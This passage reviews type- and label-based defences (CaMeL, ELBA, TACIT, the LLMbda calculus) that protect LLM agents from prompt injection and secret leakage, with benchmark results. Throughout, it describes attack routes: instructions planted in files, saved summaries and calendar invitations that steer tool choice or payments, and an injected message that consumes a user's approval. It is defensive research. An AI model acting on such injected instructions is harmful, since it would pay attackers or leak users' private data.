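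Fixing an agent's program in advance doesn't always fix the steps it takes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL without its policies on a banking task that asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In two runs where the attack succeeded, the model had written a loop with a branch for each tool, so the attacker could use the file to choose which tools the program called without changing the program itself.

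Saving an agent's results between requests creates another problem. If Monday's summary contains an injected sentence, Tuesday's program might treat it as the company's own text. *SPA* (2026) extends the plan-first design by attaching labels to saved results, so the restrictions still apply on Tuesday.

### Effect types in ELBA

ELBA, the Haskell system that Zhou and colleagues built, lets the model read a result and then write more code. It relies on types to limit what that code can do. The main example is an agent that compiles a bibliography and may write only entries fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer gives it three functions, with types roughly like these:

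```
dblpSearch      : Text → BibIO (List DOI)
dblpFetchBib    : DOI → BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile : Trusted Bib → BibIO Unit
```

A DOI identifies a publication, and `Bib` is a bibliography entry. `BibIO` is an effect type, which describes how a program may interact with the outside world. A `BibIO` program can interact with it only through these three functions. Haskell's general function for writing files has a different effect type, `IO`, so the compiler rejects any `BibIO` program that calls that function.

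`Trusted` is a wrapper that only the library can create. The model can write code that sorts or filters the fetched entries, but an entry the model makes up from memory has no wrapper, so `appendToBibFile` won't accept it. When the generated code calls another agent inside a `BibIO` program, that agent works under the same restrictions.

Zhou and colleagues prove that every property the host language's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds when a model writes parts of the program while it runs. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function of the same type, which gets code from the model, checks it and runs it. The theorem adds no guarantees beyond those the types already provide.

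In a test on 100 computer science topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI. An ordinary agent using the same model and a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong, and used about 65 times as many input tokens. The ordinary agent didn't have the DBLP functions, so some of the difference may come from the better source rather than the types. The test also didn't measure whether the citations were relevant, and the type `Trusted Bib` doesn't guarantee that they are, because a correct entry for an unrelated paper has the same type.

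### Tracked capabilities in TACIT

A capability is a program value that code must hold in order to use a resource, such as a file or a network connection. TACIT, the Scala system described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, records in a function's type which capabilities the function holds. Suppose `mail` is the capability to send email:

```
letter => letter.length       : Text -> Nat
letter => mail.send(letter)   : Text ->{mail} Unit
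```

The first function is pure. The type of the second shows that it uses `mail`.

TACIT uses this distinction to keep confidential data away from the model that writes the code. Suppose a passenger's letter describes an illness. The program receives it as a value `secret` of type `Classified[Text]`. The wrapper's `map` function accepts only pure functions, and it wraps the result again:

```
secret.map(letter => letter.length)       accepted, Classified[Nat]
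secret.map(letter => mail.send(letter))   rejected by the compiler
```

If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the content, but the model receives only asterisks. The program can send the wrapped letter to a second model that the company trusts, perhaps one on its own computers, and get back a wrapped summary.

A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, can't provide this protection. The agent is allowed to read the letter and to contact the model in the cloud. The leak occurs when the agent passes data from the letter to that model, and a sandbox doesn't track that.

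The developers tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. Each of two models attempted 131 trials, 120 with injections and 11 in which the user tried to get the secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in any output. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The wrapper didn't reduce the number of legitimate tasks completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it, partly because the unprotected agent often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user.

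On other tasks, TACIT's cost ranges from nothing to a lot. Its small gains over tool calls in customer service came with a small loss in programming, where MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. That is a difference of 5 problems out of 300. The developers also tried AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in everyday office, banking and travel tasks, and compared their results with CaMeL's published scores:

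| Tasks completed (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini, CaMeL | o4-mini, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Workspace | 53.8 | 50.5 | 81.4 | 52.9 |
| Slack | 48.6 | 40.0 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 68.6 |

The paper calls these scores comparable, but with o4-mini, TACIT scored 29 points lower on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. Only one of 1,926 injections against TACIT counted as a success, and it was harmless. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, and the benchmark's scorer checks only for that hotel's name.

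### Information-flow labels in the LLMbda calculus

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. The LLMbda calculus of Garby and colleagues is a lambda calculus with constructs for conversations with a model. Every value has a label that marks it as untrusted, secret, both or neither, and a result inherits the labels of everything that influenced it.

If the model reads a passenger's letter and returns an account number, that number is labeled untrusted. The conversation and every later reply in it also become untrusted. To keep the main conversation trusted, the program can have the model read the letter in a temporary conversation and then discard that conversation. Functions with serious consequences check the labels of their arguments, so `pay` can reject an untrusted account number.

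The calculus has a noninterference theorem, which says that changing only the data an observer may not see leaves the results the observer can see unchanged. For the bus company, rewriting letter 612 therefore can't affect any result that lacks the "untrusted" label, and confidential letters can't affect any public result. Since a model's replies are partly random, the theorem is about the probabilities of results rather than single runs.

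There is one exception. Hidden data may affect whether a run produces a result at all, for example because a label check stops it. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that two versions of a run, which differ only in hidden data, produce no result. Then

$$\Delta \le \frac{p + q}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all visible results. If the two versions fail 2% and 4% of the time, $\Delta$ is at most 0.03. If both always finish, the visible results have exactly the same probabilities.

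Proofs are useful here because label tracking is easy to get wrong. CaMeL, for instance, updates a variable's label only in the branch of an `if` that runs. If the condition depends on a secret, a variable can keep its public label even though its value reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues checked their theorems in the proof assistant Lean, and the theorems apply to the same interpreter that runs their agents.

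Strict labels also block reasonable requests. If a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the payment has to depend on untrusted data. The calculus therefore has `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. This weakens the protection against manipulation but, by a second theorem, it can't expose secrets. The risk is small when the value has only a few possible options. For example, if the model sorts letters into eight categories, an endorsed category carries at most three bits of information from the letter's author.

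Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in the calculus and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the contents, as the task required, and the labels couldn't show whether the bill was genuine.

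Labels provided only part of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that a program for the user's task would never use. Writing the program before reading the data is generally enough to stop these attacks.

### What policies cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too easy to show much difference between systems. On its Slack tasks, four recent models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack in both ELBA and CaMeL, even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received text with an injection, they removed its real task, so that it acted on the injected instructions. They ran the 105 combinations seven times, for a total of 735 runs per model:

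| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policies stopped every attack, but the agents completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks. (The perfect score includes some manual corrections. AgentDojo's scorer wrongly counted 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a harmless web page.)

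This result is evidence for information-flow control, not for effect types like `BibIO`. In this test, ELBA used LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks labels while the program runs, after it has passed the type checker, and stops it when it attempts something forbidden. Once a program had read from an untrusted source, it could do only what that source had permission to do, which also ruled out many legitimate actions.

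When both systems enforced policies, ELBA still completed about twice as many of the 21 Slack tasks as CaMeL without attacks (8 to 10 versus 4 to 6, depending on the model). Without policies, they performed almost equally, with ELBA completing 14 to 18 tasks and CaMeL 13 to 17. Zhou and colleagues attribute CaMeL's lower score to its strict separation between writing the program and reading the data, but the two systems also enforced different policies, which could explain part of the gap. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because its agents write new code in response to what they read.

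Garby and colleagues found a similar drop in task completion on the banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of them without policies and 37.5% with policies, which doesn't fit the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL maintains comparable task performance. Randori completed 65% to 75% with its label checks always on, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and it can endorse data. Without endorsement, its score fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about 20 points because the suite has only 16 tasks.

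How much these restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness seems to depend more on the policy than on the mechanism. TACIT's wrapper protected a single folder and gave the agent a permitted way to work with the contents, so the agent lost no usefulness in that test. ELBA's policy restricted nearly everything the agent did after reading a stranger's message. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) warns, based on field tests, that developers turn protections off entirely when narrow policies make an agent much less useful.

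A scaffold can instead ask a person to approve actions it would otherwise block. Each approval has to be limited to the exact action approved. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, but the approval permits any one message. An injected message with private data uses up the approval, and the system then blocks the real reply.

### What remains outside

A system can enforce a policy perfectly even if the policy is wrong. Suppose the bus company labels its calendar as trusted, although outsiders can add invitations to it. Every later check then treats an instruction injected through an invitation as the company's own text.

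The types also allow any harmful action within the authority the developer has granted. An agent that may edit the files in a folder can overwrite them all with nonsense. Even if `pay` accepts only registered passengers, the agent can still refund the wrong passenger.

False content of the right type also passes the type check. A letter that manipulates the model into answering "no" produces a valid 0, as does an ordinary misreading.

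Most of these types and labels don't limit time or money, so developers need separate caps, as with LACUNA. Someone could also learn something about a secret by measuring running time, because a pure function inside TACIT's wrapper could take longer for one secret than for another.

TACIT's guarantees depend on the Scala compiler, the system that runs the code and a library of about 1,000 lines. The compiler's capability tracking is still experimental, and no proof yet covers the restricted version of Scala that TACIT uses. Programmers can mark a library module as safe, which exempts it from the restrictions, so a mistake in that module could break the guarantees. If the agent starts an outside program, the type checker can't control what that program does.

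The LLMbda calculus needs less trust because its theorems cover the interpreter. But the theorems assume that the developer has labelled every data source correctly and put checks on every dangerous function. The calculus also treats all data sources as part of the program. In the banking tests, the bank was a simulation written in the calculus, whereas a real bank would need connecting code that the proofs don't cover. If that code failed to label an incoming message as untrusted, an account number from the message could pass the check in `pay` without endorsement.
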